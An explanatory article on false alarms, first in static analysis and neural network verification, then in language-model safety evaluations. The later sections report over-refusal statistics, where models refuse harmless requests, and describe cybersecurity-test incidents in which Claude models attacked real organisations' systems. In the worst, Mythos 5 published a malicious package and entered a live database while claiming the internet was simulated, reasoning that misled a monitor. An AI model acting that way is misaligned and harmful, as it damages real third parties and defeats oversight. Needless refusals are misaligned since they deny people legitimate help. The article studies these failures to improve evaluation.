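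*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), an account by the developers of Coverity's commercial bug-finding tool, describes a programmer who insisted during a customer demonstration that C allows a program to write one position past the end of an array. C does not allow this, but a heated argument failed to change the programmer's mind. Coverity found that users generally labelled a report false if they didn't understand it. For many years the company left out checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, because these errors were harder to explain than to find.

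Neural network verifiers may be especially prone to this problem because their output is often just "unknown" or an input made up of hundreds of numbers. A developer who sees the network behave correctly on a spurious counterexample may reasonably conclude that the alarm was false, so the verifier's message should explain that the property remains unproved.

### Google's limit and what it measures

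At Google, a check that stops a program from building must have no effective false positives. A check that comments during code review, when a colleague reads a proposed change, must keep its rate of effective false positives below 10%. Sadowski and colleagues admit that one of them chose 10% "somewhat arbitrarily", but they found that it suited developers and matched the limits at other companies.

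Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, explain how Google enforces the limit for code review. Each warning comes with buttons that let people call it not useful, ask the programmer to fix it or, where the tool suggests a correction, apply that correction. If N, P and A are the numbers of clicks on these three buttons, then

not-useful rate = N / (N + P + A)

Google puts an analyser on probation if its rate reaches 10%, and its author must then show progress towards fixing the problem. Google may switch the analyser off immediately if the rate exceeds 25%. One analyser, which checks the documentation in Java programs, had left probation when a new bug caused a sharp rise in complaints. Its author found the cause from the click records and released a fix about nine weeks after the bug appeared.

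This rate doesn't fully match the definition of an effective false positive. The formula counts only clicks, so it leaves out warnings that developers ignore, even though ignoring a warning is not a positive action. Suppose a tool shows 1,000 warnings, and developers mark 5 as not useful, ask for fixes to 100 and click nothing on the other 895. The not-useful rate is 4.8%, which is within the limit. The effective false positive rate could be from 0.5%, if developers quietly fixed all 895, to 90%, if they ignored them all.

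In 2015, Google's system produced about 93,000 findings on an average day and received 716 requests for a fix and 48 complaints. Most of the findings concerned unchanged lines of code, which the review tool hides by default, and Sadowski and colleagues could not measure how many of the rest anyone had read. Google's overall figure of just under 5% may therefore reflect how often developers are annoyed enough to complain more than how often they ignore a warning.

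Most recommendations in Amazon's data also received no response. *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, by Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, lists 10,010 recommendations from five rules, with 1,053 positive and 388 negative responses. Even if each response concerned a different recommendation, about 86% of the recommendations received no response.

A warning that developers ignore isn't necessarily false. Luo and colleagues compare security warnings about passwords in a program's code with warnings about weak encryption. Removing a password is usually easy, so developers tend to do it at once. Replacing a weak encryption method may require changes to other systems that use it, which can take months. Developers therefore fix fewer of the encryption problems immediately, even when they accept that the warnings are correct, though they may apply the advice in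 their next project. A team that keeps only the checks with high fix rates will favour problems that are easy to fix over serious ones.

### Ignoring the tool or hiding its output

Programmers at Google repeatedly ignored compiler warnings, which appear while a program is being built but don't stop the build. Google therefore stopped showing warnings during builds. It now either fixes every existing case and turns the check into an error that halts the build, or shows the warning during code review.

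Suppressing a whole category of warnings is more selective, but it can conceal a fault in the tool. Google's review system once let each developer hide the results of particular analysers. Objective-C developers hid all results from the style checkers, and web developers usually hid those from the HTML checker. When Google removed the setting, developers complained immediately, and Google learned from the complaints that a C++ checker had been running on Objective-C files and producing nonsense. Google fixed that error and switched off the HTML checker because it was so rarely useful. While developers could hide the results, they had no reason to report either problem.

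In the Microsoft survey, 46% of developers suppressed warnings in some way. Suppressing a single warning is sensible if someone has investigated it, but a rule that hides a whole category also hides future warnings that nobody has seen.

A tool can also fall out of everyday use. Google tried three times to introduce FindBugs, a tool for Java programs. In 2006 it ran the tool every night and listed the results on a separate web page, which few people visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Google then added the warnings to code review, where effective false positives made developers lose confidence in the tool. It removed the warnings from code review in 2011, when it replaced its review software. By 2014 only 35 developers ran FindBugs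 themselves, 20 of them just once that year.

Facebook's experience suggests that a low rate of false alarms isn't enough to stop developers from ignoring a tool's reports. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), the team behind the Infer tool first ran it overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to suitable developers. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the tool's reports were false, yet developers fixed almost none of the assigned issues. When the team moved the same analysis to code review, developers fixed more than 70% of the reported issues.

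The comparison was not a controlled experiment. The overnight reports covered old code, while the reviews covered changes that developers were still working on and could easily correct. But the false positive rate was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The developers' explanation was that an overnight report forced them to put aside their current task and often concerned code they knew little about.

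For a neural network, the equivalent of code review might be when someone proposes deploying a new version. The person who trained it then still remembers what changed and can go back to the previous version.

### Fixing the easy bugs first

Guo and Engler (2009), in *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, tracked what developers did with 2,125 reports that Coverity's tool produced about the Linux kernel between February 2006 and December 2007. Developers triaged 61% of the reports, marking each as a true bug, a false positive or unsure.

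The type of fault best predicted whether anyone would look at a report. Developers triaged 86% of reports about reading a value before the program had set it, but only 38% of reports about unsafe use of a negative return value. They generally gave less attention to checks with more false positives (correlation −0.49). For two of the three checks with the most false positives, attention fell sharply after the first scan.

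| Type of fault | Triaged after first scan | Triaged after later scans |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe use of a null return value (noisiest) | 72% | 37% |
| Use of a resource after its release (second noisiest) | 72% | 41% |
| Unsafe use of a negative return value (third noisiest) | 36% | 43% |
| All reports | 63% | 59% |

Guo and Engler attribute the two falls to lost trust, and one developer told them that false positives make people more likely to neglect later reports. The third check doesn't fit this pattern, but it produced only 42 reports. Difficulty also matters, since another developer had skipped reports partly because they looked too hard to diagnose, and the checks on return values often require reading several functions.

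Developers tended to handle the simplest reports first. The typical fix for a Coverity report changed three lines, compared with 11 for all changes to Linux. Developers marked as unsure 54% of the reports they reached after more than a year, compared with 17% of those they reached sooner. Difficult reports therefore tended to go unresolved, although some may have been the most serious.

A neural network team could easily develop the same habit of ignoring difficult alarms. Running the network, attacking it and refining the analysis will settle the easy alarms, so the remaining ones will be the hardest to decide. A weekly chart of cleared alarms would show steady progress even if nobody ever looked at the remaining ones.

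Files and directories with more reports that developers had dismissed also tended to have more bugs that users later reported, with correlations of 0.15 for files and 0.42 for directories. Guo and Engler suggest that complicated code may confuse both the tool and the programmer. A dismissed alarm could then mark code that needs closer inspection, even when the reported fault isn't there.

### Giving up soundness to reduce noise

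Companies that sell or maintain these tools also respond to false alarms. Coverity deliberately made its tool unsound, which let it skip any kind of code that caused many false alarms, including whole files. It usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs, and it aimed for a false positive rate below 20% in its established checks.

The company found that false alarm rates above 30% easily caused people to ignore the tool. Users who distrusted it labelled complicated but real bugs as false alarms, which reduced their trust further. The first few reports mattered most, and three false ones in a row could make people dismiss the tool.

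Some neural network checkers would almost certainly fail this test. On the MNIST network CNN-small ADV, between 96.5% and 98.5% of α-CROWN's alarms were false. If a developer picked three of them at random, the chance that all three were false would be between 90% and 96%. On CNN-A-Adv, where between 49% and 63% of alarms were false, the chance would be between 12% and 25%. At Coverity's target false alarm rate of 20%, it would be less than 1%.

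Facebook made a similar tradeoff when it built a tool to detect data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. The researchers had planned to prove that programs contained no races, but a team of Android engineers needed help before the proof tool would be ready. The researchers therefore built a faster tool and gave up the proof. They showed instead that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the tool reports only real races. The tool can miss races, but its reports are more likely to be worth reading.

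Giving up soundness to avoid false alarms makes less sense for neural network verifiers, because they would lose their main advantage over attacks, which already report only real violations. Developers can instead reduce false alarms by, for example, using a tighter relaxation or retraining the network.

### When developers accept the noise

When Christakis and Bird asked developers to choose, 49.3% wanted fewer false positives even if the tool missed some real faults, while 50.7% wanted it to find more real faults even if they had to deal with more false positives. Yet the same developers ranked false positives well above missed faults as a practical annoyance. People notice the false alarms they receive, but usually learn about a missed fault only if it causes trouble.

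The acceptable number of false alarms depends partly on how much harm a missed fault could do. Facebook accepts more false positives from tools that look for security and privacy problems, and its security engineers review many of those reports before they reach other developers. One of these tools, Zoncolan, detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs. People acted on more than 80% of its reports, so a tool that is allowed more false positives doesn't necessarily produce many of them.

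O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, reports seeing developers on various projects work through many false positives in case a few warnings were real. He quotes a user of one very expensive tool who thought it was worthwhile despite its apparently random errors, because it caught bugs that people missed. These are anecdotes from a programmer's blog, but they suggest that the false-positive limits of 10% or 20% at large software companies don't apply everywhere.

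### Tuning a sound analyser for flight software

Astrée is the closest of these tools to a neural network verifier. It is a sound analyser that tries to prove that a C program can never divide by zero, exceed the range of a numeric type or make certain other errors. It computes an overapproximation of every state the program can reach, so it raises false alarms in the same way as a neural network verifier.

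Engineers at Airbus needed to remove every false alarm. Souyris and Delmas explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that someone has to work backwards through the program from each alarm to decide whether the error could happen. This is slow, and because people make mistakes, every alarm cleared by hand weakens the final proof.

Ignoring an alarm is also dangerous, because one alarm can hide others. Suppose X lies between 0 and 10, and two consecutive lines both calculate 1/X. Astrée assumes that the program stops at the first error, so by the second line it treats X as at least 1 and raises no alarm there. An engineer who ignores the first alarm therefore gets no warning about the second division.

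Souyris and Delmas tested Astrée on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took around six hours. The first produced 467 alarms, and adjusting the general settings reduced this to 327. To investigate the rest, they recommend following the computed ranges backwards until one suddenly widens. The engineer then copies the code responsible into a small program, where each test is much quicker, and tries more precise settings. The engineer adds the ones that work to the full analysis. The analysis stays sound as long as Astrée checks any hints the engineer gives it and the engineer's assumptions about the program's surroundings are true.

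Settings alone can't remove every false alarm. Flight software uses digital filters, which smooth a stream of measurements, and early versions of Astrée greatly overestimated the range of their outputs. Its developers removed all the resulting false alarms by adding a method designed for filters. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes the general approach, in which developers refine an analyser for one family of programs and users then adapt it to a particular program. Delmas and Souyris add that this requires developers and users to work closely together.

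Cousot, Cousot and colleagues report that the static analyzer Astrée completed a proof for large and complex control software in a few hours with no false alarms. The first such success was with the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, according to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, a page from ENS, the French university where researchers developed the tool.

The aircraft programs that Astrée checks are unusually regular. Software generates most of their code, they run on a fixed schedule, and their branches and loops are short. A verifier might be tailored in a similar way to a set of neural networks with one architecture and one purpose, such as the 45 networks of ACAS Xu. This probably would not work for a general verifier that has to handle any network. Astrée's success also depended on years of specialist work, which a company may be willing to pay for in an aircraft but not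 in most other products.

### Sorting alarms automatically

For teams with too many alarms, Guo and Engler suggest using software to rank reports by how likely developers are to triage them, and mention that Google already used such a system. Developers then see useful reports while they are still forming an opinion of the tool. But the ranking predicts which reports developers will look at, not which faults are real. In Linux, it would push reports about negative return values to the bottom of the list, partly because they are hard to diagnose.

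A language model could instead read each warning along with the surrounding code and judge whether the fault is real. Any test of such a sorter should report separately how many real faults it discards, because overall accuracy can hide that loss. Suppose 800 of 1,000 alarms are false. A sorter that discarded every alarm would be right 80% of the time. If a sorter instead removed 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones, it would be right 91% of the time but would discard ten real faults. Developers would then see 270 alarms, about 30% of them false.

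Errors in automatic sorting can also distort a team's measurements. Luo and colleagues trained a language model to classify developers' comments as positive or negative, with just over 80% accuracy. If such a model misread 20% of both types, a rule with 5% negative comments would appear to have 23%. A team that allows at most 10% negative comments might then switch off a good rule because of the classifier's mistakes.

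For neural networks, a stronger verifier can prove that an alarm is false, so developers can discard that alarm without affecting soundness. A language model's opinion that an alarm looks false isn't a proof, and a team that deletes alarms on this basis can no longer claim that the property holds. The team can avoid this problem by using the language model only to rank undecided alarms for human review.

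### Setting an alarm budget

An alarm budget limits how many alarms a tool may send people in a given period. A percentage limit like Google's works poorly for a sound checker, because the share of alarms that are false rises as the network gets safer. By the formula given earlier, a checker that keeps false alarms under 10% of all alarms can flag up to about 11% of safe inputs if half of all inputs are safe, but only about 0.11% if 99% are safe. Improving the network could therefore push a good checker over the limit.

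A limit on the number of alarms avoids this. If a team has ten hours a week and an alarm takes half an hour to investigate, its budget is 20 alarms a week. The following procedure keeps the tool within that budget without hiding real faults:

1. Let the computer do its part first. It should run the network on each candidate, attack the network and try a stronger verifier before an alarm reaches a person.
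2. Send confirmed violations to people before undecided alarms, and reserve some time each week for the oldest undecided ones. Otherwise the difficult alarms may wait indefinitely.
3. If there are still too many alarms, postpone the less important properties or give the noisy ones to a specialist team. Google does this with some of its noisier checks, which run overnight. Record postponed alarms as unexamined, not as false.
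4. Record how each alarm ended: the team fixed a real fault, accepted a real fault, proved the alarm false, left it undecided or never examined it.
5. Measure the action rate, which is the share of all alarms shown to people that led to a change in the network, the property or the conditions of use. Include the alarms that nobody answered.
6. When the action rate is low, find out why before switching anything off. The message may be unclear, the relaxation may be loose, or the property may forbid harmless behaviour.
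7. Audit a random sample of dismissed alarms, using someone who didn't make the original decisions.

The audit needs a reasonably large sample. If 5% of the dismissed alarms are real, a random sample of 59 has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. An auditor who checks 59 and finds no real ones can therefore be about 95% confident that the true share is below 5%. If the team dismissed 600 alarms, nearly 30 of them could still be real. Lowering the limit to 1% would take a sample of about 300.

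An auditor should count an alarm as false only if a verifier can prove that it is. If the only evidence is that another attack failed, the alarm goes back to the undecided group. The team shouldn't carry old dismissals over to a retrained network, because training can change every weight and a previously safe input may no longer be safe.

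## False positives in behavioural safety evaluations

Developers of large language models rely heavily on behavioural evaluations, which run a model on chosen inputs and score its outputs. These tests involve no overapproximation, so they never report an output that the model can't produce, but they can still report danger where there is none. For example, a tester might ask a model how to poison someone and receive a murder mystery scene with no usable instructions. A grader that counts every answer except a refusal as harmful would record a failure. A tighter calculation wouldn't remove this error, because the model did produce the answer and the grader misjudged it.

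In this section, a positive result is a report of danger, as in the bug finder's convention described earlier.

### Graders that misread the answer

Large evaluations produce more answers than people can read, so testers use software to grade them. The simplest graders search for stock refusal phrases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared this method with pairs of language-model judges on 7,664 prompts. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges gave it 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%, because the model words its refusals conversationally. A test that treats every apparent non-refusal as dangerous would therefore raise false alarms about Opus 5 and miss some answers from GPT-5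 mini.

Researchers now mostly use language models as graders. StrongREJECT, an influential example from 2024, scores each response for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Later studies compared such graders with human labels and found that error rates vary widely.

One of the better results comes from *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how tense and language affect safety. Its automated judge agreed with two human experts' labels on 234 of 270 responses. The study reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 responses (10 and 26). The usual definitions divide false positives by the number of safe responses and false negatives by the number of unsafe ones. The judge's "unsafe" verdicts were right 94.4% of the time, which implies about 75 safe responses and 195 unsafe ones, so both rates are about 13% by the usual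 definitions.

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 150 of 300 responses unsafe, while human graders labelled 136 unsafe. At least 14 of GPT-4o's 150 flags (9%) were therefore false by the human standard. The number could be higher, because the totals would be the same if GPT-4o had also missed some unsafe responses and wrongly flagged an equal number of safe ones.

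Graders do worse on difficult responses. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 responses, most of them chosen because the automated grader had given inconsistent verdicts or none. The person rejected 60 of the grader's 402 reports of harm (15%) and found 152 harmful responses the grader had missed. Because the misses outnumbered the false positives, the grader made the models look safer on this sample than they were.

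The weakest results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tested four published judges on responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, both directly and through several kinds of attack, and collected 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. On direct requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For one of the models, a second judge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

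These figures probably overstate how often the judges fail in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's grader had already marked as harmful, so the set leaves out most plain refusals that a judge would easily recognise.

Even if a judge rarely makes mistakes, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of responses it checks. An attack called Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, and testers usually count it as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, after 1,000 harmless responses, and it is almost certain after 10,000.

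*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for the judge's false positives by multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirm. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flags are correct, five flagged responses give an 83% chance that at least one is harmful. That figure assumes the judge's errors are independent, which is doubtful when all five responses answer the same request.

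### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A model raises a false alarm when it refuses a harmless question that looks dangerous, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Researchers measure these refusals with sets of similar prompts, including XSTest (2023), OR-Bench (2024) and FalseReject (2025), which is one of the harder sets.

In August 2026 Jordan sent these and other prompts once each to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judges from other companies agreed. For Opus 5, Jordan also reports how often Anthropic's input filter stopped a prompt before the model could finish a reply. The table gives percentages of prompts.

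| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, blocked by filter | 1.2 | 17.4 | 13.0 | 34.6 |
| Opus 5, refused by model | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
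| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish these models, since a refusal rate of 0.4% on its 250 prompts is a single refusal. The rates differ a lot on the harder sets. Haiku 4.5 refused more harmful requests than any other model and also more harmless ones, which suggests a tradeoff between the two kinds of error. The tradeoff is not fixed, however, because Opus 5 and its filter together stopped 94.3% of the HarmBench requests, almost the same as GPT-5 mini, but stopped only 28.7% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject, compared with 36.7% for GPT-5 mini.

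On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter accounts for about 74% of the harmless prompts that Opus 5 didn't answer, so retraining the model could fix only about a quarter of these failures. Over the whole collection, the filter blocked 517 of 5,914 harmless prompts (8.7%) and about 22% of the 601 harmful ones. It presumably blocked so few harmful prompts because it covers only certain kinds of harm and leaves the rest to the model.

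A filter's false-positive rate should be much lower on ordinary conversations than on these benchmarks, whose designers chose prompts that look dangerous. But people in some professions ask such questions every day. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts, including 12 benign ones that each model received five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 55 of the 60 trials, or 91.7%. The published margin of error, from 82% to 96%, was calculated as if the 60 trials were independent, although there were only 12 different prompts. Even so, a biologist would have found the model almost useless for these questions, and a general benchmark could easily have missed the problem.

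Whether a refusal is a false positive also depends on who labelled the request as harmless. Jordan used the labels that came with each benchmark. In a follow-up test, Jordan rewrote 265 requests that models had sometimes refused. The originals asked for usable material, such as instructions or code, and the rewritten versions asked for explanations of the same topics. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time, so alarming words alone can't explain the original refusals. The models were reacting to what the answer would let someone do, and a cautious expert might agree with some of the refusals. Expert-rejected counterexamples raise the same difficulty, because the written standard and the expert's judgement differ there too.

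### Detectors with a low threshold

Many safety systems give each conversation a danger score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose four conversations that involve misuse score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and six harmless ones score 7, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. A threshold of 8 catches two cases of misuse with no false positives. Lowering it to 6 catches a third but adds one false positive, and lowering it to 3 catches all four with two false positives. A company that worries more about missing misuse than about reviewing harmless conversations will choose a low threshold.

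Published results for a detector usually give one error rate at a fixed value of the other. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a detector that Anthropic uses to monitor conversations. After Claude replies to a user, the system adds a short instruction telling the model to state whether the request may be harmful, name the type of harm and give a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

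The stronger classifier is another AI system, so these figures measure agreement between two systems rather than accuracy against human labels. A conversation that both wrongly flag counts as a success. Even a 1% false positive rate produces 10,000 flags per million harmless conversations, which is why the priority score matters. A false flag affects the user less here than under the input filter because it leads to a review without stopping the answer.

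Searches through old test records use low thresholds for the same reason. In 2026 Anthropic looked for cases where its models had reached the internet during tests. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a deliberately broad first stage that looked for signs such as public web addresses and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts in a second stage and found four serious incidents, all already known. Almost every first-stage flag was therefore a false alarm about serious harm, though many may have correctly identified internet access. The broad search was reasonable because the narrower one had missed cases, but the final result depends on Claude's review, which could also have missed some.

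Automated auditing tools such as Petri use one model to set up a situation and play the user, and another to score the resulting transcript. An audit can raise a false alarm if the second model misreads the transcript, or if the first creates a situation that would never arise in practice.

### Scenarios that provoke the conduct

Cybersecurity tests require models to act in ways that would be alarming anywhere else. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The prompts stated that the models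 had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

The design of the exercises contributed to the harmful actions. None of the prompts said which systems the models were allowed to attack. To measure the effect of this omission, Anthropic replayed one transcript from points near the harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

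| Reminder inserted | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A tester could therefore report almost any rate of misconduct by moving or removing one instruction. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and extra filters are running.

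These are good reasons not to treat the results as a rate of misconduct in everyday use, but they don't show that the conduct was harmless.

### When "it was only a test" was the wrong conclusion

Anthropic first said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. The models had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated, so Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets believing they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

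In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company and found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. It had also read that someone at the target company would regularly install a Python package whose name nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public library for Python packages. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It tried many email providers and looked for money to pay for a phone number before it found a way to register. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and all of them probably belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

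The model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real people's software. It then became fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

In one test of this claim, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the transcript separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as real. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so while pursuing the task.

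Next, Anthropic replayed the moment when the model committed to the upload, varying the evidence that the target was a real system. With stronger evidence, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The rate at which it took actions outside the test environment stayed near 45%. If the model had taken these actions because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made them less frequent.

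The evidence has limits. When an inserted line stated that the target was a live host on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. The replays also began partway through a transcript that already contained misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it. Among the other models, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, and Opus 4.7 had recognised from the start that its target was a real company.

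Even a sincere mistake would not have justified the dismissal. "It was only a test" is reassuring if a model misbehaves only when it believes it is in a test and can also tell a test from reality. Whether or not Mythos 5 misbehaves only in what it believes are tests, it failed to recognise that this was real, and real companies were affected. Anthropic now describes the conduct as biased reasoning and recklessness. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

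### How to check a flagged result

The natural first step is to read the transcript, which often shows at once whether the grader misunderstood an answer. It helps to look at what the model did before reading its explanation. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Filters for dangerous cyber activity would have blocked the incident.

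Repeating a run shows whether the behaviour was a fluke. Jordan sent each refused, non-harmful prompt four more times. Depending on the model, between 2% and 15% of these prompts produced a mixture of refusals and answers. Under looser rules for counting disputed replies, the share rose to between 22% and 35%. Most results were stable, but a single run could be misleading.

If a model doesn't misbehave when a test is repeated, that doesn't prove the first result was a false positive. The internal research model that stopped its attack continued attacking in most of Anthropic's replays, so it may have stopped by chance. If a model misbehaves in 30% of runs, three repeats will all show no misbehaviour about a third of the time. Repeating a test also doesn't correct a grader that misreads the same phrase every time.

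Adding another grader can catch some of those errors, but two graders often share the same weakness. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other graders were wrong about a response, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time. On some requests, people disagreed with a nearly unanimous verdict from the graders. Human readers are a better check when the stakes justify the time, but they also disagree with each other. The two experts who checked the 270 responses mentioned earlier had an agreement score of 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

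Grader errors tend to distort comparisons between conditions less than single rates. Anthropic relied heavily on automated graders in its investigation and couldn't check all their verdicts by hand. It places the most confidence in differences between conditions, such as replays with and without an added clue. If a grader overcounts by a similar amount in both conditions, the difference can still be informative.

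Changing the wording of a scenario tests whether the result depends on one phrase. In *RefusalBench*, Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the biology prompts in their original framing and 86.7% in one of the four alternatives. Opus 4.7 refused between 94% and 100% in all five framings. Testing only one framing would have badly misrepresented Nova Pro's refusal rate but not Opus 4.7's.

The preceding conversation also affects whether a model answers. Jordan asked nine models for critical opinions about types of institution, such as which one was worst at admitting its mistakes, and kept the final question identical while varying what came before it. Opus 5 answered 29% of these questions when they came first, 11% after a harmless, seemingly unrelated factual question on the same topic, and 66% after it had refused a more extreme version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates in the same three conditions were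 25%, about 1% and about 2%.

Testers should decide beforehand which variations of a scenario to run, and report the results of all of them. Someone who keeps rewording a scenario until the alarm disappears has not shown that the alarm was false, just as a team can't make a network safer by loosening the property being checked after each violation. The most useful variations change one fact that should matter, such as whether the target is real or whether anyone authorised the attack. If the model behaves the same way when that fact changes, the excuse based on it is probably wrong.

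### What developers do about false positives

Developers can retune a filter that blocks too much, but they may also face pressure to block more. According to the commentary post *AI #173*, Claude Fable 5 was out of service for part of June 2026, and the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to fix a jailbreak before the model returned. The post argues that nobody can fully separate secure coding from hacking, so Anthropic could fix the jailbreak only by removing much of the model's ability to code. Montti (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, that the model had returned with a new classifier that might cause false positives.

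The argument in *AI #173* is plausible for requests where attackers and defenders need the same code, but it doesn't follow that every reduction in misuse requires an equal increase in false positives. On general requests, Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini stopped the same share of harmful prompts but different shares of harmless ones, so better filters and training can reduce false positives without allowing more misuse.

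Researchers also replace tests that no longer give useful results. XSTest can still reveal a sudden rise in refusals, but harder sets such as FalseReject are better for comparing current models. Another option is to remove requests that graders can't score reliably. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept the 41 of its 100 requests that judges scored most accurately, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. This reduces false positives, but it may also remove subtle harms from the test. Propaganda, for instance, may be harder for a judge to recognise than explicit violence, and if those requests are removed, a model that produces propaganda will score better than it should.

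After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic added a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise with no solution inside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the rates imply for real systems, but after the earlier mistake it doesn't treat those statements as a reason to ignore the result.

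Companies can also delay a release until their filters improve. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

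The quoted explanation doesn't mention overblocking, the blocking of harmless requests. CyberScoop attributes the delay to the risk of misuse and unauthorised actions, which suggests that Anthropic was mainly worried about what its safeguards would miss. A standard for classifiers could also limit how many harmless requests they block, so overblocking may have contributed to the delay, but neither report gives evidence that it did.

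## What an alarm and a clean result prove under each method

Alarms and clean results mean different things under sound checking and behavioural evaluation.

| Question | Sound checker | Behavioural evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What does an alarm prove? | Only that the checker couldn't prove the property, unless it supplies a concrete counterexample | That the model produced the flagged output, which may be harmless |
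| What does a clean result prove? | That the property holds for every permitted input to the modelled network | That the grader found no failure on the inputs tried |
| Where do false alarms come from? | Overapproximation | Misjudged answers and unrealistic scenarios |
| Does more computation remove them? | Often, through refinement | Rarely, because repeated runs repeat the grader's mistakes |
| Who can settle a dispute? | Anyone with the network and a strong enough verifier | People who can judge whether the output is harmful |

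### The evidence behind each verdict

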